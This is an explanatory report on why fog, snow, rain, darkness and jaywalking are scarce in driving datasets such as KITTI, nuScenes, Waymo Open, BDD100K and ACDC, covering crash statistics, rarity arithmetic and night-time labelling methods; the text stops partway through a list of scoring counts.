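# Rare weather, darkness and unusual behaviour in driving datasets: why they are scarce and how safety datasets can supply them

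## Why rare conditions are scarce in recorded driving and why that matters

A driving dataset is a collection of recordings from sensors on road vehicles, usually with labels that mark the cars, people and road surface. Engineers train automated vehicles on some recordings and test them on others. Most recordings show ordinary traffic in daylight and fair weather, because people do most of their driving then. Fewer hours contain fog, snow, heavy rain, darkness or unexpected behaviour, such as a pedestrian crossing an unlit road far from any crossing, or a driver swerving into a gap barely longer than the car.

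The scarcity matters because the software in an automated vehicle learns largely from examples. If few of those examples show people in fog, the software may fail to detect them. Its makers may not discover the failure until the vehicle is in traffic if their test recordings also contain little fog.

### From sensors to training data

Automated vehicles sense the road with cameras, lidar and radar, in various combinations. A camera records colour and texture, which software needs to read a traffic light or tell a pedestrian from a post. It depends on light from the sun, street lamps or headlights, and it gives distance only indirectly. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It works at night because it supplies its own light, but fog droplets and snowflakes also reflect the pulses, which weakens the reflection from objects behind them. Radar uses radio waves, which pass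 through fog and rain with much less loss, and it measures speed directly. Its picture is coarse, so a person can be hard to distinguish from a nearby railing.

A car's sensors produce a lot of data. In *Adver-City* (Karvat and Givigi, 2024), a dataset of simulated drives, each virtual car has four colour cameras and a lidar that records 1.2 million points a second. The lidar makes ten scans a second, or 36,000 in an hour of driving. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which software turns the measurements into action in three steps: perception (what is where), prediction (where each thing will go) and planning (what the car should do).

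To train the perception step, annotators label recordings by drawing boxes around the vehicles and people. A neural network predicts the boxes, and a training program compares the predictions with the labels and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Engineers keep some recordings out of training to use as test data. They have to hold back whole drives rather than single images, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a network could score well by memorizing the training images.

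Averaging over a test set can also hide a weakness. If 1% of the pedestrians in the set stand in fog, a detector that finds 95% of those in clear air and none of those in fog still scores 94% overall.

How much fog a test set should contain depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, light and traffic that an automated driving system is designed to handle. A robotaxi company that excluded dense fog from its ODD would still want recordings of fog, because fog can thicken during a trip and the vehicle has to detect the change early enough to stop somewhere safe.

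Every ODD has a long tail of many kinds of situation, such as crashes and breakdowns, that are each rare but together matter for safety. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (Zimmer et al., 2025) describes 128 days of traffic recorded by roadside sensors on a stretch of the A9 motorway in Munich. Software analysed 12,290 fifteen-minute videos, about 3,070 hours, and counted 831,969 vehicles. It flagged 120 breakdowns, or one for every 26 hours of video. The published dataset contains ten crash sequences. These counts are approximate, because the software's rules can detect only rear-end crashes. Even so, they show how much ordinary traffic researchers have to record to capture a handful of emergencies, which nobody can safely stage at motorway speed.

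Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Karvat and Givigi measured its effect on a vehicle detector that other researchers had trained on simulated drives without bad weather. They ran the detector, without retraining it, on simulated rain, fog and glare, and scored it by average precision. This score is out of 100, and it rises as the detector finds more vehicles and falls with false alarms. With cameras and lidar together, in light daytime traffic, the detector scored 46.70 in clear weather and 37.83 in heavy rain with fog, a drop of 19%.

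Yet the same detector had scored 70.27 on a clear-weather test from its own dataset. New streets and a different sensor layout lowered its score more than the weather did, so fog is only one of several sources of distribution shift. With lidar alone, the score barely changed, from 53.22 in clear weather to 54.31 in foggy rain. Real droplets scatter laser light, so this result probably has more to do with the simulator than with the sensor.

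### Three meanings of "underrepresented"

A condition can be underrepresented in a dataset relative to how often it occurs, how much harm occurs in it, or how much data a model needs to learn it. These comparisons can give different answers for the same recordings.

Exposure, the share of driving time or distance spent in a condition, is the basis for comparing a dataset with how often that condition occurs on the road. In its *Nighttime Visibility Overview*, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) puts about a quarter of American travel after dark. By that standard, a 1,000-hour dataset with 250 hours recorded at night has the right amount of night driving.

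Night driving seems underrepresented in the same dataset when compared with road deaths, since about three in four pedestrians killed on American roads die in darkness.

The amount of data a model needs is harder to state as a percentage, because learning depends on the number and variety of separate encounters. Jaywalking here means crossing a road away from a crossing or against a signal, whether or not local law forbids it. If someone jaywalks in front of the recording car once every ten hours (an assumed rate), the 250 night hours contain about 25 jaywalkers. Those 25 would have to cover lit and unlit streets, dark coats and reflective jackets, and walking and running, and the engineers would need to keep some of them back for testing. A ten-second encounter gives 100 lidar scans, all of the same person in the same coat.

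Low visibility accounts for only about 1% of American crash deaths, so a dataset with 1% fog would match both fog's share of deaths and a plausible guess at its share of driving. But 1,000 hours of such data would include only ten hours of fog, with one jaywalker at the assumed rate. People who call fog underrepresented therefore usually mean that models have too few examples to learn from, while the case for more night driving data can also be based on deaths.

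### Crashes, deaths and exposure

The American figures come mainly from two federal agencies. FHWA publishes five-year averages for weather in *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its latest count of pedestrian deaths in *Pedestrians* (2026). The best national source on exposure at night is a 2017 household travel survey, which researchers analysed for the National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025).

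| United States | Share of crashes or deaths | Exposure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All road deaths, night | About half of deaths | About a quarter of travel | FHWA |
| Pedestrian deaths, darkness, 2024 | 76% of deaths | 22% of walking trips and 20% of vehicle miles from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., 2017 | NHTSA, National Academies |
| Pedestrian deaths away from intersections, 2024 | 73% of deaths | Unknown | NHTSA |
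| Adverse weather, 2019–2023 | 12% of crashes, 9% of deaths | No share of driving given | FHWA |
| Rain and mist, 2019–2023 | 10% of crashes, 7% of deaths | No share of driving given | FHWA |
| Low visibility (fog, smoke, blowing snow or dust), 2019–2023 | 1% of crashes, 1% of deaths | No share of driving given | FHWA |

Half of all road deaths happen at night, when only a quarter of travel takes place, so a mile at night is about three times as deadly as a mile by day. In 2017, about 75% of pedestrian deaths happened in darkness, while 22% of walking trips took place in the evening and night hours, which suggests that the risk of death per walking trip is roughly ten times as high at night as by day.

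That second ratio is rough. The survey records when a trip began but not whether it was dark, so a walk at 5:30 p.m. in December counts as day and one at 7 p.m. in June counts as night. The season matters a good deal in the north. Washington State's traffic safety commission (WTSC) found that about two-thirds of fatal crashes in December happened in darkness, while two-thirds of those in July happened in daylight. The National Academies also warn that the survey's sample is small once analysts divide it by hour and type of travel.

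Distance walked would be a better measure than trips, but Jackson, Raymond and Macek (2026) note in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* that the United States has no good national figure for miles walked. They project 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, 7% fewer than the states reported for 2024. The breakdown of deaths by light condition ends at 2024 because the preliminary state counts don't include it.

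No one knows how many people cross American roads away from intersections, so the 73% in the table does not give the risk of crossing there. It does not measure jaywalking either, because some of the dead were stranded motorists, road workers or tow-truck drivers.

Exposure data, such as the distance people walk, make it possible to measure risk as well as count deaths. The British government's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* records 409 pedestrian deaths in 2024, down 39% since 2004, while the distance people walked rose by 21%. Deaths per mile walked therefore fell by about half. Between 2020 and 2024, 61% of British pedestrian deaths occurred more than 20 metres from a junction, similar to the American pattern. In the European Union, 3,690 pedestrians died in 2023, almost one in five road deaths, according to NTUA, the Athens technical university that helps compile the European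 Commission's figures.

Adverse weather accounts for a larger share of crashes than of deaths, probably because drivers slow down. FHWA reports that average freeway speed falls by 5 to 40% in heavy snow. Low visibility is an exception, with 488 deaths in about 32,900 crashes a year, or 15 deaths per thousand crashes, compared with 5 per thousand in rain. An older figure, 22% of crashes, still circulates. It comes from an earlier edition, FHWA's *How Do Weather Events Impact Roads?*, which covered 2005 to 2014 and also counted crashes on slick pavement under a clear sky, so the drop from 22% to 12% is not evidence that roads became safer in the rain.

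Data on how much people drive in bad weather are fragmentary. Karvat and Givigi cite research that rain falls over land 8% of the time and raises the risk of an accident by 70%. Those numbers do not match the American ones. If Americans did 8% of their driving in rain and had 10% of their crashes in it, rain would raise the risk by about a quarter rather than 70%. Rainfall averaged over the world's land is a poor guide to the weather people drive in, because it doesn't account for when and where they drive, and bad weather itself reduces driving. According to FHWA, freeway traffic falls by about 14% in heavy rain and by 30 to 44% in heavy snow.

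Crash shares are also an imperfect guide to which conditions are difficult for an automated vehicle. FHWA attributes part of the toll at night to drink and fatigue, which don't affect automated vehicles. Setting the share of night driving in a dataset at 76% to match pedestrian deaths would therefore partly reflect the weaknesses of human drivers. The death figures are good evidence that datasets should include far more night driving than its share of traffic, but they don't determine how many hours to collect.

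### Multiplying rare rates

Rare conditions become much rarer in combination. Assume, for the sake of arithmetic, that night makes up 10% of a fleet's hours, that fog makes up 1%, and that the fleet meets one jaywalker in every 10 hours. If the three are independent, meaning that none makes another more or less likely, then:

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.1 per hour = 0.0001 per hour

The fleet meets a jaywalker in fog at night once in 10,000 hours on average, so recording thirty examples would take about 300,000 hours. A hundred cars that each record eight hours every day would need 375 days to reach that total. A fleet that stops after 10,000 hours has a 37% chance of having recorded no such encounter.

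Assuming that these conditions occur independently is convenient but wrong. Fog often forms on clear, cool nights and burns off after sunrise. If 3% of night hours are foggy instead of 1%, the encounter happens three times as often, and collecting the thirty examples takes 100,000 hours. Pedestrian deaths show a similar link between rain and darkness. The National Academies found that from 2010 to 2020, 84% of pedestrian deaths in rain happened in the dark, compared with 73% in clear weather. Deaths reflect danger as well as frequency, so this does not prove that people walk more on rainy nights, but it is hard to explain if the conditions combine by chance.

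The error can also go the other way, because few people are out on foot at three on a foggy morning. If jaywalkers are ten times scarcer in those hours than on average, and fog is still present for 1% of the night, the encounter happens once in 100,000 hours, and collecting thirty examples takes three million hours.

The correct calculation multiplies the share of hours at night, the share of *night* hours with fog, and the rate of jaywalkers in *foggy night* hours. Nobody has good values for that last rate, which differs by city and season. Fleets also do not sample the year at random. Managers may send drivers home in bad weather or base the cars in a dry city, and then extra driving on the same schedule will not supply the missing hours.

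### The curse of rarity

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named the wider problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024. The curse is that safety-critical events are very rare in an environment with a great many variables, so most of what a vehicle records contains almost no information about them.

Rare events make testing difficult because measuring how often they occur takes many hours of driving. If a fraction *p* of hours contains a dangerous event, a fleet that records *N* hours will capture *Np* events on average, and the relative error in its estimate of *p* will be about 1/√(*Np*). Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 events, which means 100/*p* hours. If *p* is one in 10,000, that is a million hours. If engineers improve the vehicle until the event is ten times rarer, they need ten times as much driving to confirm the new rate as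 precisely.

Scarcity also makes rare events harder to learn. A network typically learns from small batches of images, and the training program adjusts it after each batch. If one image in 10,000 shows the rare event, about 97% of 256-image batches contain no example of it, so their adjustments reflect only ordinary driving, much of which the network already handles well. When an example does appear, the other 255 images in the batch dilute its effect, and the correction it suggests is noisy because it depends on the details of one scene. The problem is worse because driving scenes vary in so many ways that two rare events seldom resemble each other. For example, the network must learn different things from a child behind a parked van and a cyclist in spray from a lorry.

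The estimate of 300,000 hours applies to data gathered by driving around without choosing what to record or keep. A team can instead wait for fog and drive in it, or search old recordings for jaywalkers. It can also show the network its few rare examples more often, though repeating thirty jaywalkers a thousand times adds no new clothing or lighting. The network also need not learn each combination from scratch, since much of what it knows about pedestrians in clear air and parked cars in fog should carry over to pedestrians in fog. Experiments are needed to measure how much carries over. Where the transfer is good, a team needs far fewer than 300,000 hours.

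Newer methods generate driving scenes, which in principle lets developers train on more dangerous events without recording more hours of driving. Zeng and Dong survey "world models", networks that learn from driving logs how a scene develops and can then produce scenes that no one recorded. Some researchers train a planner inside such a model, where it can run many drives in parallel. Others use the model to generate physically plausible collisions and near misses, or images of conditions that a dataset lacks.

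In 2026, Zeng and Dong still describe rare events as sparse and expensive to validate, and list the gap between simulated and real driving among the unsolved problems. A generator trained on clear-weather logs has few examples of fog to learn from. To test whether its fog is good enough, engineers need recordings of real fog to compare it with.

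## What KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset contain

*Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) names KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset as three public datasets that dominate academic research on automated driving. The common complaint that such datasets show mostly clear days is true of some but not of others, as a comparison with two more datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, shows.

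### Where, when and how the teams recorded

KITTI is the oldest of the five. Its makers drove around the German city of Karlsruhe with stereo cameras and a lidar on five days between 26 September and 3 October 2011, only in daytime. *CROWD* (2026), which compares collections of driving video, puts the raw recordings at about six hours. The labelled benchmark covers an hour and a half.

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) describes a longer campaign that covered 50 cities, most of them German, over several months of spring, summer and autumn. The team labelled 25,000 images, 5,000 of them in fine detail. It chose not to record in heavy rain or snow because it believed such weather required specialized techniques and datasets.

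Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) at nuTonomy, a company developing automated cars, planned the driving routes for *nuScenes* to include night, rain and cloud. They drove two cars in Boston and Singapore, chose 15 hours of driving from a larger archive, and then picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each by hand. They looked for dense traffic, ambulances, animals, jaywalkers, and varied weather and light. Rain appears in 19.4% of the labelled frames and night in 11.6%.

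The robotaxi company Waymo released a dataset of similar size in the same year. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,150 scenes, again of 20 seconds each, from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. Of the 1,000 scenes meant for training and validation, 806 show daytime, 102 night and 92 dawn. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *SPG*, checked the weather metadata and found that 99.40% of the frames were dry. The other 0.6% is about 1,200 frames, or two minutes of driving. Waymo has since enlarged the dataset to 2,030 scenes, so these shares describe only the original release.

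Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) built *BDD100K* from drivers' dashcam footage instead of sending out their own cars. With support from the dashcam company Nexar, they collected 100,000 clips of 40 seconds each from tens of thousands of drivers. The clips come from New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other populous parts of the United States. Annotators labelled one frame from each clip and tagged its weather and time of day. The counts appear in a supplement to the conference version, *BDD100K* (2020).

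| Dataset | Place and season | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, five days in autumn | None | None | Not reported | Not reported | *CROWD*, Caesar and colleagues |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly German, spring to autumn | None | None | None | Not reported | *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Caesar and colleagues |
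| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 11.6% | 19.4% | Not reported | Not reported | Caesar and colleagues |
| Waymo Open, original release | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 10.2% | 0.6% or less | Not reported | Not reported | Sun and colleagues, Xu and colleagues |
| BDD100K | United States | 40.0% | 7.1% | 7.9% | 0.2% | *BDD100K* |

The BDD100K shares are out of all 100,000 images, about 12% of which have no usable weather tag.

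A dataset may contain weather that published descriptions of it don't list. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) lists only two kinds of weather for the Waymo data, but the frames counted as dry could include a foggy morning in San Francisco. The same survey describes the dataset as having "comprehensive coverage of driving conditions". Some images in nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 labelled images from the nuScenes team, show snow, according to *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023).

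The label "rain" is also imprecise. It can mean a downpour or only a road still wet after a shower, and the 19.4% figure for nuScenes does not separate the two. A wet road affects sensors only through reflections and spray, while falling rain also weakens the lidar signal and settles on lenses. BDD100K tags the weather but not the state of the road.

Unusual behaviour is harder to count, because the labels mostly record an object's type and position and seldom whether it is breaking a rule. The nuScenes team did search for jaywalkers and had annotators mention them in written captions. Some types of road user are also scarce. The lidar labels in the Waymo data track about 60,000 vehicles and 23,000 pedestrians but only 620 cyclists.

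### Is the bias towards clear days real?

KITTI and Cityscapes contain no night driving, and the Cityscapes team deliberately avoided bad weather. The original Waymo release is nearly as limited, with four in five scenes recorded by day and almost no rain.

nuScenes is more mixed. Caesar and colleagues give separate shares for night and rain without saying how far they overlap. If no frame shows both, dry daytime makes up 69% of the dataset; if every night frame is also rainy, it makes up 81%. Most of nuScenes is therefore dry daytime driving, but its share of rain is well above the 8% of the time that rain falls over land.

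The complaint that driving datasets consist mostly of clear daytime scenes is wrong about BDD100K. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) counts 12,454 training images from clear days, about 18% of the 70,000 total, and 22,884 from clear nights. Including partly cloudy days raises the daytime share to 24%. Rainy nights and snowy nights each have more than 2,000 images.

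Those night counts need some caution. Annotators tagged 7,551 daytime images as overcast but only 72 night images, which is surely too few. They probably could not see the clouds at night and chose "clear", and they may have missed thin fog for the same reason. Some tags are also wrong. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) shows several images tagged "rainy" that have clear or cloudy skies, and *Cross-Domain Car Detection Using Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2019) reports day images tagged as night and night images tagged as day, which its authors had to find by eye.

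BDD100K has only 181 foggy images in 100,000, and 13 of them are in the validation set. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) used the dataset to score detectors on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy weather, but left out fog because 13 images were too few to give a representative result.

Percentages also don't show the amount of driving recorded. The 10.2% of Waymo scenes recorded at night last 34 minutes altogether. The 40% in BDD100K come from about 440 hours of video, although annotators drew detection boxes on only one frame per clip. For training a network on many different people in the dark, BDD100K's 40,000 night scenes are far more useful than one would expect from comparing the two percentages. However, Waymo's scenes include lidar data and BDD100K's do not, so a team cannot use BDD100K instead of Waymo to train a lidar detector for night driving.

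Xu and colleagues trained PointPillars, a network that finds objects from lidar alone, on the nearly rainless Waymo data. Its average precision for vehicles was 56.5 on that dataset's validation scenes but only 34.7 on a second Waymo dataset, recorded almost entirely in rain in Kirkland, Washington. In the Kirkland data, the lidar lost nearly twice as many points per frame, and about 27% fewer points landed on each vehicle.

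To check that Kirkland was not the cause, they scored the network on the few dry frames from the town and got 56.0, almost the same as where it was trained. Going by the published shares, this control has at most about 400 frames, equivalent to two scenes. But the lost lidar points give a physical reason for the drop, and a 22-point fall in score is hard to attribute to a change of location. The drop also makes the simulated foggy rain in Adver-City, which left a lidar detector's score almost unchanged, look even less realistic.

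Yu and colleagues ran a similar test for darkness. They trained the same detector three times, each time on 30,000 BDD100K images, and tested it separately on daytime images and on images from night, dawn and dusk.

| Training images | Score by day | Score at night, dawn and dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Night, dawn and dusk only | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mixture | 29.5 | 26.0 |

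Training on the mixture gave the best results in the dark, although only about 14,000 of its images came from night, dawn or dusk, judging by the dataset's overall shares. The network evidently applied what it learned from daytime cars and pedestrians to dark scenes. Compared with training on day images alone, the mixture scored 2.4 points higher in the dark and 1.1 points lower by day. It still scored 3.5 points lower in the dark than in daylight, so even a dataset with almost as much darkness as day does not close the gap, though some of the difference may come from the scenes in the two test sets.

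### Causes of the skew

The choice of city explains much of the weather in these datasets. Phoenix, a desert city, supplied 379 of the 1,000 Waymo scenes. When Waymo recorded in Kirkland, 98% of frames were rainy, up from under 1%. Singapore, which supplied 45% of the labelled frames in nuScenes, has no winter. The time of year matters as much, because a team that records for one week in autumn, or stops before winter, will get no snow wherever it drives.

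Working hours probably account for part of the shortage of night driving. Paid crews recorded nuScenes and the Waymo data, and only 10 to 12% of each is night driving, whereas a quarter of American travel takes place after dark. Private drivers who were Nexar customers recorded BDD100K, and 40% of it is night driving. That is well above the national share, so BDD100K can't be a representative sample of American driving either. Nexar's customers may drive late more than most people do, or someone may have selected for night clips.

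Safety rules that keep test drivers off the road in bad weather would also reduce how much of it these datasets contain. Outsiders can't easily judge the size of this effect because companies don't report which drives they cancel.

Bad weather also spoils the recordings. Drops on a lens blur the picture, and snow can cover a sensor completely. *ACDC* (2021), a dataset devoted to adverse conditions, used a camera mounted outside the windscreen at night and in clear weather but inside it in fog, rain and snow, presumably to keep the lens clean. A roof-mounted lidar has no windscreen to protect it. It loses some points and records false ones, and Sun and colleagues found that a weak, stretched-out return is a strong sign of a "spurious object" such as dust, fog or rain.

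Engineers may then discard the recordings that look worst. This is a plausible cause of the scarcity, but selection can also add rare conditions to a dataset. The nuScenes team kept about a third of the 15 hours it had shortlisted, choosing recordings to add variety in weather and light. The dataset's 19.4% share of rain is therefore partly a result of this selection, and is a poor guide to how often it rained during recording.

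Annotation is expensive even in good weather. People drew all of the roughly 12 million lidar boxes in the Waymo data by hand, about 50 per frame, and the company checked them in several rounds. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues labelled two frames from each second of recording, although their lidar made 20 scans in that time. Fog and darkness make each box slower to draw and easier to get wrong, because the annotator can't see the edge of the car clearly. With a fixed budget, a team gets more labels, and more reliable ones, from clear images.

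These causes matter more because researchers have mostly kept using the same datasets after their gaps became known. A new method is easiest to publish when reviewers can compare its score with earlier scores on the same test, so each paper that uses KITTI or nuScenes gives the next author a reason to use it too. This can turn a sensible decision into a lasting bias, as it did with Cityscapes. Its team left out heavy rain and snow, expecting other datasets to cover them, but those datasets never drew the same attention.

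### Hundreds of datasets that few people use

Yoo and colleagues tried to measure that habit. They searched the database Semantic Scholar for papers citing any of the five datasets in the table above, and found more than 26,000. They used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to screen the titles and abstracts for papers that seemed to present newly recorded, real-world driving data. They then checked the list by hand and removed simulations, relabelled versions of older datasets and other derivative work. That left 647 papers from 2012 to 2026, although the appendix gives 642 in one place.

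The count of 647 papers is more likely too low than too high. The search missed any dataset paper that cites none of the five, and the manual check could only remove papers, not restore those the model had wrongly rejected. But the rules also admitted small collections and test-track recordings, so not all 647 papers describe datasets as large as nuScenes.

A few of these datasets receive the overwhelming majority of citations, while hundreds have few or none. The recordings come from nearly 50 countries. China has produced the most datasets, but those from the United States and Germany have the most citations. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure, since people can cite a dataset without using it. Citation counts also depend on a dataset's age, since KITTI has had 14 years to accumulate them and a dataset from 2025 has had one.

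Yoo and colleagues conclude that varied data is scarce partly because existing datasets are underused. Someone who needs night driving in snow has no catalogue to search by weather and light. Even a suitable dataset may have a dead download link or labels that don't suit the task, and its file format will probably need its own converter. Yoo and colleagues propose a shared platform with searchable descriptions and common formats, where one group could contribute recordings and another the labels.

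They also tested whether the neglected datasets contain anything current models can't handle. They ran Alpamayo 1.5, an end-to-end driving model from NVIDIA, on Seeing Through Fog, recorded in bad weather in northern Europe, and on METEOR, which shows unruly traffic in India. The model misread traffic lights, gave priority to the wrong road users and handled unpredictable ones badly. SAM 3, Meta's general-purpose model for outlining objects in images, missed road surfaces in bad weather and regional types of emergency vehicle.

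Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative. They show examples of failure but report neither a failure rate nor a matching test on familiar data, which would be needed to measure how much worse the models performed. The camera, country and weather also changed at once, so fog may not explain all the mistakes on the foggy European roads. The examples do establish that the datasets contain scenes these models get wrong.

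A smaller test in the appendix has numbers. Yoo and colleagues took 800 frames from Seeing Through Fog, 100 for each combination of four weather conditions with day or night, and asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to name the weather. The best of the three, Qwen3-VL-8B, had these scores:

| Weather | Correct by day | Correct at night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
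| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The other two models recognized light fog at night in 4% and 5% of frames. Some of the disagreements are about wording. The 8B model called 53 of the 200 clear frames snowy, but in 47 of those it also reported a snow-covered road, so it may have been describing snow on the ground under a clear sky. The fog result is harder to explain this way, because any answer of "fog" counted as correct, whether the fog was light or dense. A team that used such a model to search its archive for fog would miss most of the light fog recorded at night.

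Small datasets can be useful for testing. The hundred frames in this test were enough to reveal a serious weakness, though they would be far too few to fix it by training. Yoo and colleagues concede that many datasets of rare conditions are orders of magnitude smaller than nuScenes or the Waymo data. Better use of these datasets should improve testing soon. Whether they would supply enough fog for training depends on how many hours of it they contain in total, which cannot be worked out from the number of papers.

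### Will larger industry releases be enough?

Some researchers would leave the neglected datasets alone, since people may be ignoring them because they are poor. Yoo and colleagues reply that nobody can currently tell the poor datasets from the merely obscure ones. The more serious objection is that companies are already releasing larger and harder datasets, which will make the scattered academic ones unnecessary. Waymo, for instance, has published a dataset of rare events for end-to-end driving.

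Yoo and colleagues argue that companies record where they expect to do business, and that a robotaxi operator has little commercial reason to collect data in rural Southeast Asia or in bad weather in sub-Saharan Africa. This explanation is persuasive for places but weaker for fog and snow in general. A company that wants to run a service all year in Boston or Munich needs winter recordings, although it does not have to publish them.

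NVIDIA's Physical AI Autonomous Vehicles dataset gives the strongest grounds for optimism, because it is strong evidence that industry can supply geographic variety. It contains recordings from several kinds of sensor in thousands of cities in the United States and Europe, across 25 countries, whereas KITTI, nuScenes and the original Waymo release cover six cities between them. An area that wide must include places with snowy winters and foggy autumns, but Yoo and colleagues report only the dataset's scale and geography, not the shares recorded at night or in rain, snow or fog. The recordings could all have been made in fine weather, so these figures are not yet evidence that the dataset supplies fog.

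BDD100K gives an idea of how much fog a dataset will contain if nobody seeks out bad weather. Its drivers recorded in many cities and at all hours, but only 0.2% of the images show fog. These images come from 181 clips, which would total two hours of fog if they were foggy throughout. A release ten times as large with the same share would contain twenty hours of fog, with two jaywalkers in that footage at the rate assumed earlier.

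## ACDC: labelling night, fog, rain and snow when people cannot see clearly either

The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC) supplies some of the weather and darkness that the Cityscapes team left out. Christos Sakaridis, Dengxin Dai and Luc Van Gool of ETH Zurich released it in 2021. It has 4,006 street images in adverse conditions, split about equally between fog, night, rain and snow, and each has a partner image of the same place in normal conditions. Annotators labelled every adverse image pixel by pixel, and a later version adds labels for 1,503 of the partner images.

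The main task is semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns each pixel to a class such as road, person or sky. ACDC uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so researchers can train on one dataset and test on the other. They score each class by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both the network and the annotator assigned to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigned to it. The main score is usually the mean IoU, the average over the 19 classes, given here out of 100.

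A score like this depends on correct labels, and at night the annotators often can't see what they are labelling.

### How darkness degrades an image

Photons reach a camera sensor at random, so if a pixel collects *N* photons on average, its count varies by about √*N* between exposures. This variation is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. In the unlit part of a street, the noise can exceed the difference in brightness between a dark coat and the hedge behind it. Brightening the image afterwards also amplifies the noise, so the annotator still sees grain instead of the coat's outline.

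A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves relative to the camera. At 50 km/h, a car travels 46 cm in a thirtieth of a second. If its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a signpost ten metres ahead and two metres to the side smears across about ten pixels during that exposure. A 10 cm post is itself about ten pixels wide at that distance, so two annotators can reasonably disagree about where it ends.

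Oncoming headlights saturate the pixels they fall on, and light scattered inside the lens spreads a haze over the surrounding pixels. The glare hides the car's outline and reduces the contrast of a pedestrian standing next to the headlights. A longer exposure brightens the dark pavement but worsens the glare, so no single setting suits both the pavement and the headlights.

Away from street lamps, a pedestrian is lit mainly by the recording car's headlights. At twice the distance, the person receives about a quarter of the light and covers a quarter as many pixels. Dipped headlights also point downwards, so the legs may show while the head and chest merge with the background. An annotator may then label only the legs or miss the person entirely.

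In *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020) argue that night is harder than fog, partly because artificial lights cast very different patterns on a scene. Their experiments with ACDC later supported this.

### Driving the same route twice

The three researchers dealt with unreadable images by photographing the same places in daylight. They first tried this in Dark Zurich, a dataset that *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019) introduced. They mounted a GoPro camera at the top of a car's windscreen and drove several laps around Zurich, repeating each lap within a single day from daylight through twilight into night. The training set has 3,041 day, 2,920 twilight and 2,416 night images, all unlabelled.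 For testing, they labelled 151 night images from a separate lap, and in 2020 they added 50 from another lap for validation.

Software paired the Dark Zurich images by choosing the daytime image with the nearest GPS position. This can match opposite views where a route doubles back. If the car passes a corner northbound and later returns southbound, the nearest daytime position may come from the wrong pass.

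ACDC also uses the order of the images. The car travelled in the same direction in both recordings, so the matches should keep the images in order. If the 40th night image pairs with the 52nd daytime image, the 41st must pair with the 52nd or a later one. Among the pairings that obey this rule, the software finds the one with the smallest total distance between GPS positions. It uses dynamic programming, which builds the best complete pairing from the best partial ones without trying every combination.

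Even in a well-matched pair, the camera may be a metre further left in one image than in the other, and most of the vehicles and people will have moved.

### Labelling in two passes

The annotators labelled each image in two passes. In the first, they saw only the adverse image and labelled the regions they could identify without doubt. They marked the rest "invalid", meaning that a person could not tell from this image what the region showed. A separate mask records which pixels are invalid.

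In the second pass, annotators also had the partner image and the original video from the adverse drive. A black area above a street might turn out to be a building with sky over it, and the annotator could then label both parts. The mask still recorded both as invalid, because nobody could have identified them from the night image alone. If the extra material didn't show what a region was, annotators left it unlabelled. The team limited this pass to 20 minutes per image and told annotators to start with road users and distant or unclear objects.

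After the first pass, 85% of the pixels in ACDC had a label. The second pass labelled half of the remaining 15%. Invalid pixels make up 8% of all labelled pixels in ACDC, compared with 25% in Dark Zurich, where every labelled image was taken at night.

This procedure seems to have produced better labels than ordinary annotation. Sakaridis and colleagues inspected the 345 night images in BDD100K that have pixel labels and found severe errors in about 70% of them, such as sky labelled as building. BDD100K has 40,000 night scenes, but hardly any are suitable for testing segmentation at night. In Dark Zurich, two people labelled the same 20 images independently and agreed on 93.5% of the labelled pixels. Because road, buildings and sky cover most of a street image, they could still have disagreed often about small, dark objects.

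Unlit pedestrians are still hard to label. The daytime image shows the wall behind them but not the pedestrians themselves, because they weren't there when it was taken. An annotator relying on it could label the pavement correctly and miss a person standing on it. The video is more useful, since someone invisible in one frame may walk into the headlights a second later.

### Credit for marking a pixel as invalid

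Ordinary IoU makes no allowance for doubt. A network has to choose one of the 19 classes for every pixel, and a wrong choice costs the same in a black shadow as in daylight. Sakaridis and colleagues devised the uncertainty-aware IoU (UIoU), which lets the network output "invalid" instead. For the class "person", it uses five counts of pixels:

- true positives (TP), which the network correctly labels as person;
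- false positives (FP), which it labels as person although they belong to another class;
- false negatives (FN), which show a person but which it assigns to another class;
- true invalids (TI), which show a person and which both the network and the annotators' mask mark as invalid;
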